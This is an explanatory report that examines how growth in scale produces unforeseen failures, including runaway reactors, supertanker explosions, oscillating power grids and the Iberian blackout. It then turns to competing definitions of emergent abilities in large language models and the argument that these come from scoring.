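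A better-run company might have operated the same reactor for years without an accident, so size alone cannot explain the explosion. But size made the plant depend on a cooling system, which the laboratory version had worked without.

### What the sealed cells revealed

The loss of cooling explains why the temperature rose, but most of the explosion's force came from a different reaction. To find that reaction, the Board had laboratories test T2's recipe in cells that, like a large vessel, lost very little heat through their walls. The main test cell held 116 millilitres, about a ninth of the volume of the glass reactor in which T2's chemist had seen nothing alarming.

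The first tests used open cells, where some of the liquid evaporated and carried heat away. A second burst of heating followed the first, but the pressure in the two larger cells peaked at less than 100 pounds per square inch. The investigators then sealed the cells to imitate a reactor whose vent is shut or too small. At about 350°F the sodium reacted with the organic liquid, as T2 intended. Above 390°F (199°C) it began to react with the solvent. At its fastest, this second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F a minute and the pressure by 32,000 pounds per square inch a minute, and both cells containing the full recipe burst. A cell containing only sodium, solvent and some of the mineral oil in which sodium is packed also burst.

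The second reaction could have happened in every T2 batch, including those in the glass reactor. The hottest laboratory batch had peaked at least 10 degrees below the temperature at which the reaction starts, and the production process normally ran only 40 degrees below that temperature. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no published account of the hazards of making MCMT, but a 1960 patent suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's working temperature. T2's owners probably did not know this.

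The small tests failed to reveal the danger because the chemist ran them to find a good yield, which didn't require heating the mixture until something went wrong. The sealed cells were even smaller, but they reproduced the condition that matters in a big reactor, which is that heat has almost nowhere to go. Froude had similarly reproduced a full-size ship's wave pattern by towing his models at reduced speed. The experimenters who used the sealed cells also heated the mixture well past its normal temperature, a step that matching the model to the full-size plant would not have required.

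### What a hazard study would probably have found

One of T2's consultants had advised the company to do a hazard and operability study during scale-up. In such a study, a team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if something departed from the plan, for example if the flow stopped or the temperature rose. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

The Board judged that a thorough study would probably have shown that T2 needed to measure how much heat the reaction could release and how fast, and to establish the limits of the cooling and pressure-relief systems. The team would not have had to know about the second reaction to see this. A standard question for a batch reactor is what happens if cooling fails, and that leads directly to the question of how hot the mixture would get, which only a test could have answered.

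T2 chose a safety disc that burst at 400 pounds per square inch, and its chemical engineer sized the vent for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. Once the second reaction had started, a vent set to open at 400 pounds probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disc set at 75 pounds would probably have opened during the first reaction. The liquid would then have boiled off, taking heat and ingredients with it, before the mixture reached 390°F.

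Other plants had made similar mistakes. In 2004, MFG Chemical in Dalton, Georgia, went from a 30-gallon test reactor to a 4,000-gallon one. If the two have the same shape, the larger has about a fifth of the surface per litre. The operators also added all the ingredients at once, whereas they had added them in stages in the first two test batches. The runaway reaction released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to hospital. The European Commission notes that a safety bulletin had described accidents with the same product in 1979. At a Morton International dye plant in New Jersey, which exploded in 1998, the parent company's research had identified a second reaction that started at 195°C, but nobody had told the plant. Its staff had struggled to control the temperature in eight of the 32 previous batches.

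The change of scale can be very small. In 2006, Synthron, a maker of paint additives in North Carolina, received an order for 12 per cent more than its usual batch. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), the plant superintendent put almost all of the extra reactive ingredient in at the start, so the first charge contained 45 per cent more of it than usual, in a more concentrated form. Peak heat output rose to at least 2.3 times the normal level, more than the condenser could remove, and the resulting explosion killed one worker. A former manager had scaled up new products by making batches gradually larger until the condenser seemed close to its limit. That method can work while the recipe stays the same, but it can't predict how much heat a batch will produce when the proportions change too.

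At T2, MFG and Morton, an unwanted second reaction could start at a higher temperature than the planned one. It surprised each company, although specialists already knew of this kind of hazard and had instruments and textbooks for finding it. That knowledge had spread slowly. In a 2006 survey of American chemical engineering departments, only 11 per cent required their undergraduates to study process safety. T2's accident therefore shows how little the company knew about its process, and is poor evidence that chemical reactors are inherently unpredictable.

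### Three tankers in December 1969

The explosions that followed the sudden growth of oil tankers in the 1960s were harder to explain. The largest tankers had carried about 100,000 tons, but shipyards soon launched ships with more than twice that capacity, according to Riviera's *The evolution of mobile inert gas systems in the tanker trade*. In December 1969, three new ships of about 210,000 tons, the *Marpessa*, the *Mactra* and the *Kong Haakon VII*, exploded within three weeks. The American Petroleum Institute's *Tanker Accident Study* (1970) notes that the circumstances were very similar. All three crews were washing the empty centre tanks. The explosion on the *Marpessa* killed two people, and the ship sank three days later, according to Auke Visser's International Super Tankers' *Three of the world's biggest tankers blow up within two weeks*.

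Crews washed tanks to remove the waxy sludge that crude oil leaves behind. They used jets of seawater travelling at up to 40 metres per second, which broke into spray against the steel walls. Splashing water separates electric charge, an effect noticeable near waterfalls that the German physicist Philipp Lenard described in 1892. The heavier drops fall and leave a fine, charged mist that can hang in a tank for hours. The tank may also contain a flammable mixture of air and oil vapour.

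A charged mist becomes more dangerous in a larger tank for much the same reason that a reacting liquid does. Imagine the tank as a metal sphere of radius R, connected electrically to the sea and filled with mist that has the same charge ρ in every cubic metre. A smaller sphere of radius x inside it contains charge in proportion to its volume, x³, and the electric field from that charge spreads over a surface that grows as x². The field at distance x from the centre is therefore

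E = ρx ÷ 3ε

where ε is a constant, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² in standard units. The voltage at the centre is the sum of the field along a line from there to the wall:

V = ρR² ÷ 6ε

At a fixed charge density, doubling the radius doubles the field at the wall and quadruples the voltage at the centre. If a solid sphere produced heat evenly throughout, the temperature at its centre would increase with radius in the same way as the voltage.

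Barreto (1972), in *The Oil Tanker and the Charged Mist*, reports charge densities from a centre tank of the tanker *Pegasus*, with a typical radius of 12.2 metres. One reading, taken while the crew used detergent, was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ coulombs per cubic metre, ignoring its sign. The formula gives

V = 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ × 12.2² ÷ (6 × 8.85 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 42,000 volts

This is close to the 40,000 volts that *Electrostatic Charges On Board Ships* (Hughes, 1980) gives for measurements in tanks of this kind. Real tanks are not spheres and contain beams and partitions, but the approximation works fairly well. Barreto used it to predict eight field readings, and the measured values were 8 to 73 per cent higher than predicted. He had expected them to be higher.

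The same mist is harmless in a small room. Pierce (1970), in *Waterfalls, Bathrooms and--Perhaps--Supertanker Explosions*, found charge densities of about 10⁻⁸ coulombs per cubic metre in both a bathroom and a tanker. A sphere with a tenth of the *Pegasus* tank's radius, about the size of a small bathroom, would reach 420 volts at the same charge density. At a fixed density, the energy stored in the field grows with the fifth power of the radius, so the tank holds about 1 joule and the bathroom about 0.01 millijoules. Igniting a mixture of oil vapour and air takes about 0.2 millijoules, which is 20 times the energy in the bathroom and a 5,000th of the energy in the tank.

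Pierce and a colleague had studied electricity in bathrooms several years before the explosions, and the formula is much older. Somebody could have estimated the voltage in a supertanker's tank before the first one sailed. The lack of a reason to connect a shower with an oil tanker was a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of the calculation.

### Why larger tanks held a thinner charge

The square law assumes that charge density stays the same as tanks grow, but measurements with portable washing machines showed that it was generally lower in larger tanks. Barreto attributed this to corona discharge at the sharp edges of the steelwork, where the electric field is strongest. When the field there is strong enough, the air breaks down in a faint glow and releases charge opposite in sign to that of the mist. Nearby droplets pick up this charge, and swirling air mixes them into the rest of the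 mist, neutralizing part of its charge.

If corona begins at the same wall field in every tank, then ρ × R stays constant, and a tank with twice the radius holds mist with half the charge density. The voltage then doubles, whereas applying the formula to a test in one tank would predict that it quadruples. Corona thus begins to limit the hazard as tanks get larger, but an experimenter working only with small, weakly charged tanks might never see it.

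Ships also differed in more than size. Barreto observed that high-volume fixed washing machines raised the charge density in a given tank. *The International Chamber of Shipping's Third Interim Report on Explosions* (Safety at Sea International, 1973) reviews later research and lists large machines, recirculated water and chemical additives among the possible contributors to explosions. If a bigger ship also had more powerful machines, comparing it with an older ship would mix the effects of ship size and machine power.

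### The missing spark

A high voltage in the mist does not ignite anything by itself. The corona at the edges of the steelwork releases its energy gradually, in small amounts. Hughes puts the discharges at earthed probes at about a millionth of a joule, some 200 times too weak to ignite the vapour. Barreto also argued that the corona keeps the field too low for anything like lightning. Pierce, however, had thought that a large spark had a good chance of developing, and a better one in a larger tank.

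A strong spark requires something that collects charge from the mist and then releases it all at once. Barreto suspected a falling object. He estimated that a softball-sized object charged to 6,600 volts could cause an ignition as it neared the tank wall, but he could not explain how it would pick up that much charge. Later experiments suggested that the washing water itself could collect and release the charge. Van De Weerd (1975), in *Electrostatic Charge Generation During Tank Washing*, reports tests in a 12,000-cubic-metre tank on shore and ignition experiments with isolated masses of water (water slugs). The slugs produced sparks strong enough to ignite the vapour under conditions relevant to tankers.

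Hughes describes a similar experiment in an enclosure of 12 cubic metres, 2,000 times smaller than a supertanker's centre tank. To reach the ship's voltage, the experimenters needed about 100 times the charge density. The square law predicts a factor of about 160, so the result roughly fits. As with the sealed cells at T2, the small test became useful once the experimenters knew which quantity to match. They could then drop a slug of water past an earthed probe and watch the gas ignite. But they built the rig after the explosions, to test a cause they already suspected.

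None of this proves what caused the explosions in 1969. Schon (1971) ascribed them to static electricity in *Static Electricity and Its Ignition Hazards*, but the scientists on the shipping industry's inquiry were more cautious. In August 1971, the N.Z. Press Association's *Clue to oil-tanker blasts* reported that they might never reach firm conclusions because so many things varied. Barreto wrote in 1972 that nobody had found a definite explanation. Even after the work on water slugs, Hughes guaranteed only that the slugs could produce the necessary spark, not that they had caused the explosions.

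The role of size is also less clear than three explosions in three weeks suggest. A tank with half the radius of the one on the *Pegasus* would reach about 10,000 volts at the same charge density, and 21,000 if the density doubled, as the corona argument implies. Both are above the 6,600 volts that Barreto's softball needed, so by these figures the hazard existed before supertankers. Barreto learned that unexplained fires on tankers were not rare, and he mentions the *V. A. Fogg*, which exploded and sank with 39 people while its crew was washing tanks that had held benzene. Larger tanks probably made a dangerous spark more likely, but there is no good evidence of a threshold between the old ships and the new ones.

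The safety rules reflected this uncertainty. The shipping industry's 1973 guidelines on the air in tanks during washing applied to crude carriers of every size. From 1974, however, the United States Coast Guard required new crude carriers of more than 100,000 tons that traded with the country to use inert gas. The gas leaves too little oxygen in the tank for a fire, whatever causes the spark. Riviera reports that explosions continued on ships without it.

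### The Liberty ships

Cracks in steel are another example of volume outgrowing surface, though a contested one. During the Second World War, American shipyards built the Liberty cargo ships quickly by welding the hull plates together instead of riveting them. Some of the hulls cracked suddenly, and a few broke in two. As a crack lengthens in a stretched plate, the strain energy it releases grows with the square of its length, but the energy needed to tear the steel grows only in proportion to the length. A crack four times as long therefore spreads at half the stress. In a riveted hull, a crack usually stopped at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull was in effect one piece of steel, so a crack could run all the way around it.

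On this reading, the size of the unbroken steel mattered, and a small test specimen would have passed because it was too small to contain a long crack. But much of the wartime steel also turned brittle in cold water, and the square corners of the hatches concentrated stress where cracks could start. Shipbuilders responded by rounding the corners, fitting riveted strips to stop cracks and, later, using tougher steel. Since welding, steel and design all contributed, the Liberty ships are weak evidence for a failure mechanism caused by size.

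## Power grids that oscillated once they were joined

Two power grids with no faulty parts can still fail after engineers build a line between them, because the line allows one grid to swing against the other. This swing, called an inter-area oscillation, does not exist in either grid alone. Close study of a reactor or a hull can reveal the danger inside it, but no test of a single generator, or of a whole grid before the connection, can reveal this oscillation, although a calculation can predict it. Operators accept the risk because joined grids can share reserves and supply power more cheaply and reliably.

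### Two masses joined by a spring

Every large generator contains a heavy rotor, and all the rotors in an alternating-current grid turn in step, although no shaft connects them. Larsson and Santos (2015) explain in *Balance the swing* that a rotor turning slower than the average automatically draws energy from the grid and speeds up, while a faster one gives up energy and slows down. NPTEL's *Transient Stability*, an Indian engineering course, compares the generators to weights hanging from a web of elastic strings, which represent the power lines. If one string snaps, all the weights wobble, and another string may snap.

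Suppose that the generators in grid A move together as one mass, that those in grid B do the same, and that a single line joins the two grids. The power flowing through the line depends on δ, the angle by which A's rotors lead B's. The equation, as given in *Model Predictive Frequency Control Employing Stability Constraints* (2014), is

P = Pmax × sin δ

where Pmax is the most the line can carry. For small swings the line behaves like a spring whose stiffness K is the slope of this curve, Pmax × cos δ. If A moves ahead by a small extra angle x, the line takes extra power Kx from A and delivers it to B. Let M₁ and M₂ be the inertia of A and B, meaning their resistance to a change of speed. A decelerates by Kx/M₁ and B accelerates by Kx/M₂, so the gap between them closes with an acceleration of K(1/M₁ + 1/M₂) for each unit of x. A weight on a spring obeys the same rule, and the number of swings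 per second is

f = (1 ÷ 2π) × √[K × (1/M₁ + 1/M₂)]

*Matrix Perturbation Theory of Inter-Area Oscillations* (Fritzsch, Tyloo and Jacquod, 2021) derives an equivalent result for two areas that each contain many generators. The table shows the formula's results for two hypothetical grids that at first swing once every two seconds.

| Inertia of A | Inertia of B | Stiffness of link | Swings per second | Time per swing |
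|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 s |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 s |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.125 | 8.0 s |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 2.0 s |

Growth slows the swing only if the link is not strengthened in proportion. If only B grows, the effect is limited, because A ends up swinging against a neighbour that hardly moves. A heavy flow of power also makes the line less stiff. At an angle of 60 degrees, the line has half its idle stiffness, which lowers the frequency by about 30 per cent.

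Real grids also swing slowly where their links are strong. In *Long Wavelength Coherency in Well Connected Electric Power Networks*, Fritzsch and Jacquod (2021) disturbed one point in Greece in a computer model of the continental European grid. All 981 points in Spain and Portugal swung together, although the links between areas were much too strong for the standard theory of weakly joined grids to apply. The length of the network helps to explain this. If two equal areas swing against each other 0.5 times a second, the slowest swing in a row of four such areas with equally strong links occurs 0.27 times a second, and in a row of eight, 0.14 times a second. In these slowest swings, the two ends of the row move in opposite directions, and everything between them stretches and recovers.

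### Controls that act too late

A slow swing in a power grid is harmless if it dies away, but the generators' automatic controls can cancel the damping and keep it going, as walkers did with the sway of the Millennium Bridge.

A governor adjusts the flow of water or steam to keep a turbine's speed steady. Suppose it cuts the power a fixed time after the turbine speeds up. If this delay is less than a quarter of the time a swing takes, the cut comes mostly while the rotor is still running fast, which damps the swing. With a somewhat longer delay, the cut comes mostly after the rotor has slowed, which makes the swing larger. A governor with a two-second delay would therefore damp a swing lasting 20 seconds but enlarge one lasting seven. It would hardly affect a one-second swing, because its valve and the water behind it cannot move that fast.

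Each generator also has a voltage regulator, which strengthens or weakens the rotor's magnetic field to hold the voltage steady. A fast regulator helps the generator stay in step after a sudden fault but can reduce damping afterwards. Operators have stopped persistent oscillations by switching regulators from automatic to manual, according to *Assessment of the Effect of Hydroelectric Power Plants' Governor Settings* (Gençoğlu, 2010). These controls work properly on their own, but joining two grids can create a swing at a frequency nobody set them for.

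### The American link of 1964

In 1964 engineers joined the grids of the north-western and south-western United States with a 230-kilovolt line. The combined system immediately began to oscillate about once every ten seconds (0.1 hertz). NPTEL reports that the line opened more than 100 times in its first nine months, separating the two grids each time. Nobody had planned for this, and work on computer programs that could simulate joined grids in detail was only starting. Engineers solved the problem in 1965 by modifying the governor of a hydroelectric unit, according to the textbook chapter *Power System Oscillations*.

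The planners could have found warnings in earlier oscillations. After Ontario's grid joined those of Michigan and Quebec in 1959, an oscillation of 0.25 hertz appeared, and the utility gave up its link with Quebec. In the Pacific Northwest, badly adjusted governors had produced even slower oscillations as early as 1950. As with the footbridges that swayed before 2000, people had seen the effect but had not developed a way to calculate it that others used.

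In 1968, a much stronger connection raised the frequency of the swing from 0.1 to 0.33 hertz, which was too high for governor adjustments to control. By the two-mass formula, the link had become about eleven times as stiff, if the inertia stayed the same. This time engineers had studied the problem in advance. They had planned to send 2,000 megawatts through the alternating-current lines but found too little damping above 1,300 megawatts.

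Engineers later traced much of the trouble to voltage regulators, which reinforced swings of about 0.33 hertz. Stiffening the link had moved the oscillation to a new frequency, but better control made the link useful. The remedy was the power system stabiliser, which adds a correction to the regulator, timed to oppose the swing. Simulations showed that fitting one to every generator would let the link carry 1,800 megawatts safely. Further controls raised the limit to 2,500 megawatts without any new transmission circuits.

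### The forecast for Turkey

European engineers had decades of experience with such swings when they prepared to connect Turkey. In 2008 Lehner, Weissbach and Scheffknecht, in *Oscillation Behaviour of the Enlarged UCTE Power System*, simulated the combined grid with about 630 power plant units and 6,500 transmission lines. Their model of the Turkish part reproduced well the frequency recorded during a real event, a sudden loss of 650 megawatts. The table gives their results for the main swings of one region against another, with damping measured as for the Millennium Bridge. The last column follows from the other two.

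| Grid | Time per swing | Damping | Time for the swing to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey alone | 1.5 s | 5.1% | 3 s |
| Europe without Turkey | 4.4 s | about 1% | 53 s |
| Joined, no power exchanged | 6.3 s | 2.8% | 25 s |
| Joined, Turkey importing 500 MW | 6.4 s | 4.6% | 15 s |
| Joined, Turkey exporting 500 MW | 6.3 s | 1.3% | 54 s |

The joined grid would swing more slowly than either part had. The European figure comes from a poorly damped oscillation that had already occurred there, after the loss of a large French generating unit. The connection would make a similar swing die down faster, with a period of 4.8 seconds and 7.7 per cent damping in the joined grid. But it would also add the slower swing, with Turkey moving against western Europe, and exports from Turkey would bring that one close to instability. Lehner and colleagues considered 3 per cent damping sufficient and concluded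 that the connection would not be secure without new damping measures.

Turkish engineers reached a similar conclusion. Gençoğlu expected a swing near 0.15 hertz, or one cycle about every seven seconds, which is within the range where governors respond. In simulations without countermeasures, the swing grew. Engineers visited seven of the eight hydroelectric plants on their priority list, tested the turbines and worked out new governor settings. Larsson and Santos report that before the connection, engineers also retuned power system stabilisers and set electronic voltage-control equipment to damp the swing as well.

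Turkey joined the European grid on 18 September 2010 through two lines to Bulgaria and one to Greece (ICIS Heren, *Turkey connected to European power grid*, 2010). The predicted swing appeared, usually at 0.13 to 0.15 hertz, and measurements showed that it was adequately damped. Engineers had already taken countermeasures, so nobody could test the forecast that the swing would grow without them. The forecast frequency was nearly right, even though earlier swings in the European grid had gone no lower than 0.2 hertz, according to *Low frequency oscillations in the interconnected system of Continental Europe* (Grebe, Kabouris and colleagues, 2010).

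The failure mechanism was essentially the same in 1964 and 2010, though the later grid was far larger. By 2010, engineers knew which effect to look for, had equations for it and could measure the controls that mattered. In the terms used for the dinner party, they only had to predict when a known effect would start and how strong it would be, rather than foresee one that nobody had named.

Preparing a grid for one oscillation does not ensure that it can handle others. In February 2011 the Italian grid began to oscillate against the rest of continental Europe, and the oscillation grew. Larsson and Santos link it to a large input of solar power from plants without damping controls. A monitoring system in Switzerland that had begun measuring damping two months earlier raised an alarm, and operators reduced Italy's imports after about eight minutes.

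### A planning model that showed the wrong damping

On 10 August 1996 the western American grid broke into four pieces, and 7.49 million customers lost power. The grid's planners had known about inter-area oscillation since before the breakup, which came three decades after the first troubles with the north–south link. They also had a detailed computer model of the whole system, but it was wrong about the most important quantity.

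The trouble began when a heavily loaded line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and shut down. Its power moved to other lines, and two more failed about five minutes later. Then 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to disconnect one after another because their protective equipment malfunctioned. Power started to swing between regions, and 75 seconds later the main link between Oregon and California opened.

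Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, fed this sequence of events into the standard planning model, which used data supplied by the individual utilities. In the simulation, the swings died away. In the recordings, damping was near zero at first, at a frequency of 0.266 hertz, then fell to −2.66 per cent at 0.242 hertz and finally to −7.62 per cent at 0.217 hertz. At that final damping, each swing is about 60 per cent larger than the one before, with a new swing every 4.6 seconds. The frequency fell as the two-mass formula predicts when a link softens, though the changing response of the controls may also have contributed.

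Kosterev and colleagues had to correct the model in five ways before it matched the recordings. They replaced an oversimplified description of the direct-current line to California and added automatic controls that raised output at three dams. They also slowed the simulated response of large steam turbines to the drop in frequency, and added the limits on voltage control at several plants. The simulated grid still had too much damping until they changed how customers' equipment responded to voltage, to allow for the air conditioning and irrigation running that Saturday. The corrected model gave a final damping of −6.35 per cent.

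A swing's frequency depends mostly on the inertia of the generators and the stiffness of the lines, which utilities know fairly well. Damping is a small difference between effects that add energy and effects that remove it, so modest errors in modeling controls and motors can change its sign. The designers of the Millennium Bridge had the same difficulty. Fitting five corrections to one recorded outage is also easier than predicting the next outage, so the good match after those corrections is limited evidence that the model had become reliable. Western operators responded by requiring power plants to test their performance and update the results every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

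Scale only partly explains the outage. The grid had not suddenly grown in August 1996, and it might have stayed in service that day without the failed lines and the faulty protection at McNary. But its size and long distances had made it dependent on damping that no single utility could observe in its own equipment.

### Capacitors and turbine shafts at Mohave

An oscillation can also develop between a power line and a single machine. A line's inductance, which increases with its length, impedes alternating current by opposing changes in the current. From about 1950, engineers cancelled part of this effect on long lines by inserting capacitors, which store and release charge. Farmer and Agrawal write in *Subsynchronous resonance* that some long lines had up to 70 per cent of their inductance cancelled "with little concern for side effects".

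A line with capacitors has a natural frequency, because energy passes back and forth between the capacitor and the inductance as it does between a spring and a weight. In a 60-hertz grid the frequency is

fₑ = 60 × √(share of the line's inductive effect that the capacitors cancel)

If the capacitors cancel half, the natural frequency is about 42 hertz. A turbine-generator also has natural frequencies, because its shaft acts like a long steel spring with heavy rotors along it and can twist back and forth. The generator's magnetic field turns at 60 hertz, so a stray current at 42 hertz pulls on it with a force that pulses 60 − 42 = 18 times a second. If the shaft also tends to twist 18 times a second, the twisting and the stray current strengthen each other.

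In 1970, a switching operation on the grid left a generator at the Mohave power plant in Nevada connected only through a line with capacitors. This damaged the generator's shaft, which took several months to repair. The same failure happened again in 1971, and engineers identified the cause only after that. The capacitors and the shaft could each have passed inspection, because the fault lay in the match between their frequencies. Only long lines needed capacitors, so this was a remedy for the effects of size that introduced another way to fail, much like cooling at T2.

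A related failure occurred in 2009, even though engineers already knew about this resonance. A fault in Texas left two wind farms with about 300 turbines connected through a single line with capacitors. *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011), a notice from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes oscillations that grew large enough to damage the turbines within a fifth of a second. The capacitors had interacted with the turbines' electronic controls instead of with a twisting shaft, a failure mechanism that older generators could not have had. The line was only 80 miles long, and the failure was due more to new equipment than to greater length.

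### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. It is a hard case because an inter-area oscillation contributed to the blackout but did not itself bring down the grid.

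Two oscillations preceded it. S&P Global reported that the first, about half an hour before, affected mainly Spain and Portugal. The second was the well-known swing between the eastern and western ends of the continental grid. Operators damped it partly by reducing the flow of power from Spain to France. A high-voltage line that carries little power tends to raise the voltage, because it behaves partly like a long capacitor. The voltage therefore rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

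Soon afterwards, generators began to disconnect. The first large group, totalling 355 megawatts, disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work and raises the voltage when there is too much of it. Each loss therefore pushed the voltage higher and led more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The automatic defence plan cut off customers, which helps when a grid has too little generation but could not stop the voltage from rising and tends to raise it further.

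Spain's grid had little protection against this for several reasons. Its rules allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left only a narrow margin before generators would disconnect. Renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output and did not adjust it in response to voltage. Some conventional plants did not provide the voltage support the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the coils that absorb reactive power, and only about 58 per cent of that capacity was connected just before the collapse. Some generators' protective settings disconnected them too early.

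Size is part of the explanation. A smaller European grid would not have had the same slow swing, and the response to that swing helped raise the voltage. But most of the other causes could exist in a grid of any size, and Spain's connection to a large one did not spread the blackout to the rest of Europe, which had no significant disturbance. The mix of generators is a better explanation, if it includes the rules they ran under. According to NREL, an American energy laboratory, neither the share of renewable power nor Spain's exports to France were unusual for that April. ENTSO-E's president said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). The two are hard to separate, because Spain had let renewable plants replace conventional ones without requiring them to take over voltage control,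 although ENTSO-E found that the technology to do so already existed.

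## What makes an ability of a larger model emergent

Researchers disagree about whether the abilities that larger language models gain appear suddenly. They also use the word "emergent" in at least three ways, so two people can look at the same result and disagree about whether it is emergent. In the engineering cases, people agree that the Quebec Bridge fell and that the western American grid broke apart in 1996, and they dispute only the causes.

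### Three definitions

The best-known definition, and the one used so far in this report, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolation would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near the level of random guessing and then rises well above it. Taken literally, the definition would also cover abilities that build up gradually, but CSET points out that Wei and colleagues do not count those. They give GPT-3's skill at trivia questions as an example of an impressive ability that need not be emergent, because the scores rose smoothly with scale.

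A broader sense comes from the study of complex systems, where a property is emergent if it is hard to work out from the parts. By this standard everything a network learns is emergent, whatever the network's size, because developers design only its structure and training procedure. Havlík (2025) defends a view of this kind in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. A whole network can recognise cats, for example, though no single neuron or layer can. He also cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 altered the trained network as much as starting again from completely random weights. For Havlík, the debate over scores and thresholds misses what is emergent about these systems. The broad sense is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish surprising abilities from expected ones.

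Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, ask for something else, a new and simpler description of the system's inner workings. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from a few bulk properties such as pressure, without following any molecule. For a language model, researchers would have to find a small set of internal variables that predict what the model does, so that they could ignore the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues do not require the change to be abrupt. They list five signs of emergence, and at least some should be present:

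- a new internal organisation that comes with scale
- a rapid transition to such an organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- abilities that carry over from one task to others

Krakauer and colleagues are especially wary of claims of emergence in systems that learn. Water molecules are all alike, and their collective behaviour comes from simple interactions, whereas training adjusts each of a network's weights separately to produce the behaviour the developers want. A sudden improvement in such a system is weak evidence of emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until somebody writes its last loop, and they would not call its sudden success emergent.

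They apply this test to several results. They reject double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows, because simple regression can show the same pattern. They are more impressed by unpublished work on image-recognition networks, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind where the error peaked. OthelloGPT, a model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a possible case of emergence, because researchers found a representation of the board inside it. But a later study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

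The table applies each definition to four cases.

| Case | Wei and colleagues | Broad sense | Krakauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's three-digit addition | Yes | Yes | Not on the score alone |
| GPT-3's skill at trivia | No, it rose smoothly | Yes | Not on the score alone |
| OthelloGPT's internal board | No, nobody varied the scale | Yes | Possibly |
| A pocket calculator's arithmetic | No | No, people designed it | No, people designed it |

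Wei and colleagues' definition bears more directly than the other two on whether tests of small models can be trusted. Most of the argument since 2022 has been about whether any ability meets it.

### The evidence of 2022

Wei and colleagues collected other researchers' published results for five families of models. One benchmark tested three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs of training compute, and then the scores rose. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs.

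In the second task, Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla, at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was at fault and that more scale might not be enough, so they suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM then succeeded without those changes at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about 110 times the compute at which GPT-3 began to do arithmetic.

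These results have two weaknesses as evidence of sudden change. The models were far apart in size. PaLM's next smaller version had 62 billion parameters and used about a tenth of the compute, so the graph does not show whether the ability appeared all at once or developed gradually across that gap. The same ability can also appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, although GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. Wei and colleagues expected better methods to give smaller models other abilities too. They cite one team that found that training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, and another that soon achieved something similar with 11 billion.

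Galileo's limit for a beam of a given material and shape is the same no matter who builds it, but the thresholds reported in 2022 mostly reflect what particular developers could achieve with the methods they had.

### The argument from scoring

In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rules. Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time, and that a benchmark gives a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then

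score ≈ pᴸ

The table works this out for an answer of ten tokens. The second column is the corresponding loss per token.

| Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model improves from 0.50 to 0.70, its score hardly changes, but an equal improvement from 0.70 to 0.90 raises the score from 3 to 35 per cent. A small test sharpens the contrast because, on 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, and an observer might conclude that it had no ability at all.

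Multiple-choice tests use a different all-or-nothing rule, in which the model gets a point only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. If many questions are near this threshold at once, a small change in the probabilities can raise the score sharply.

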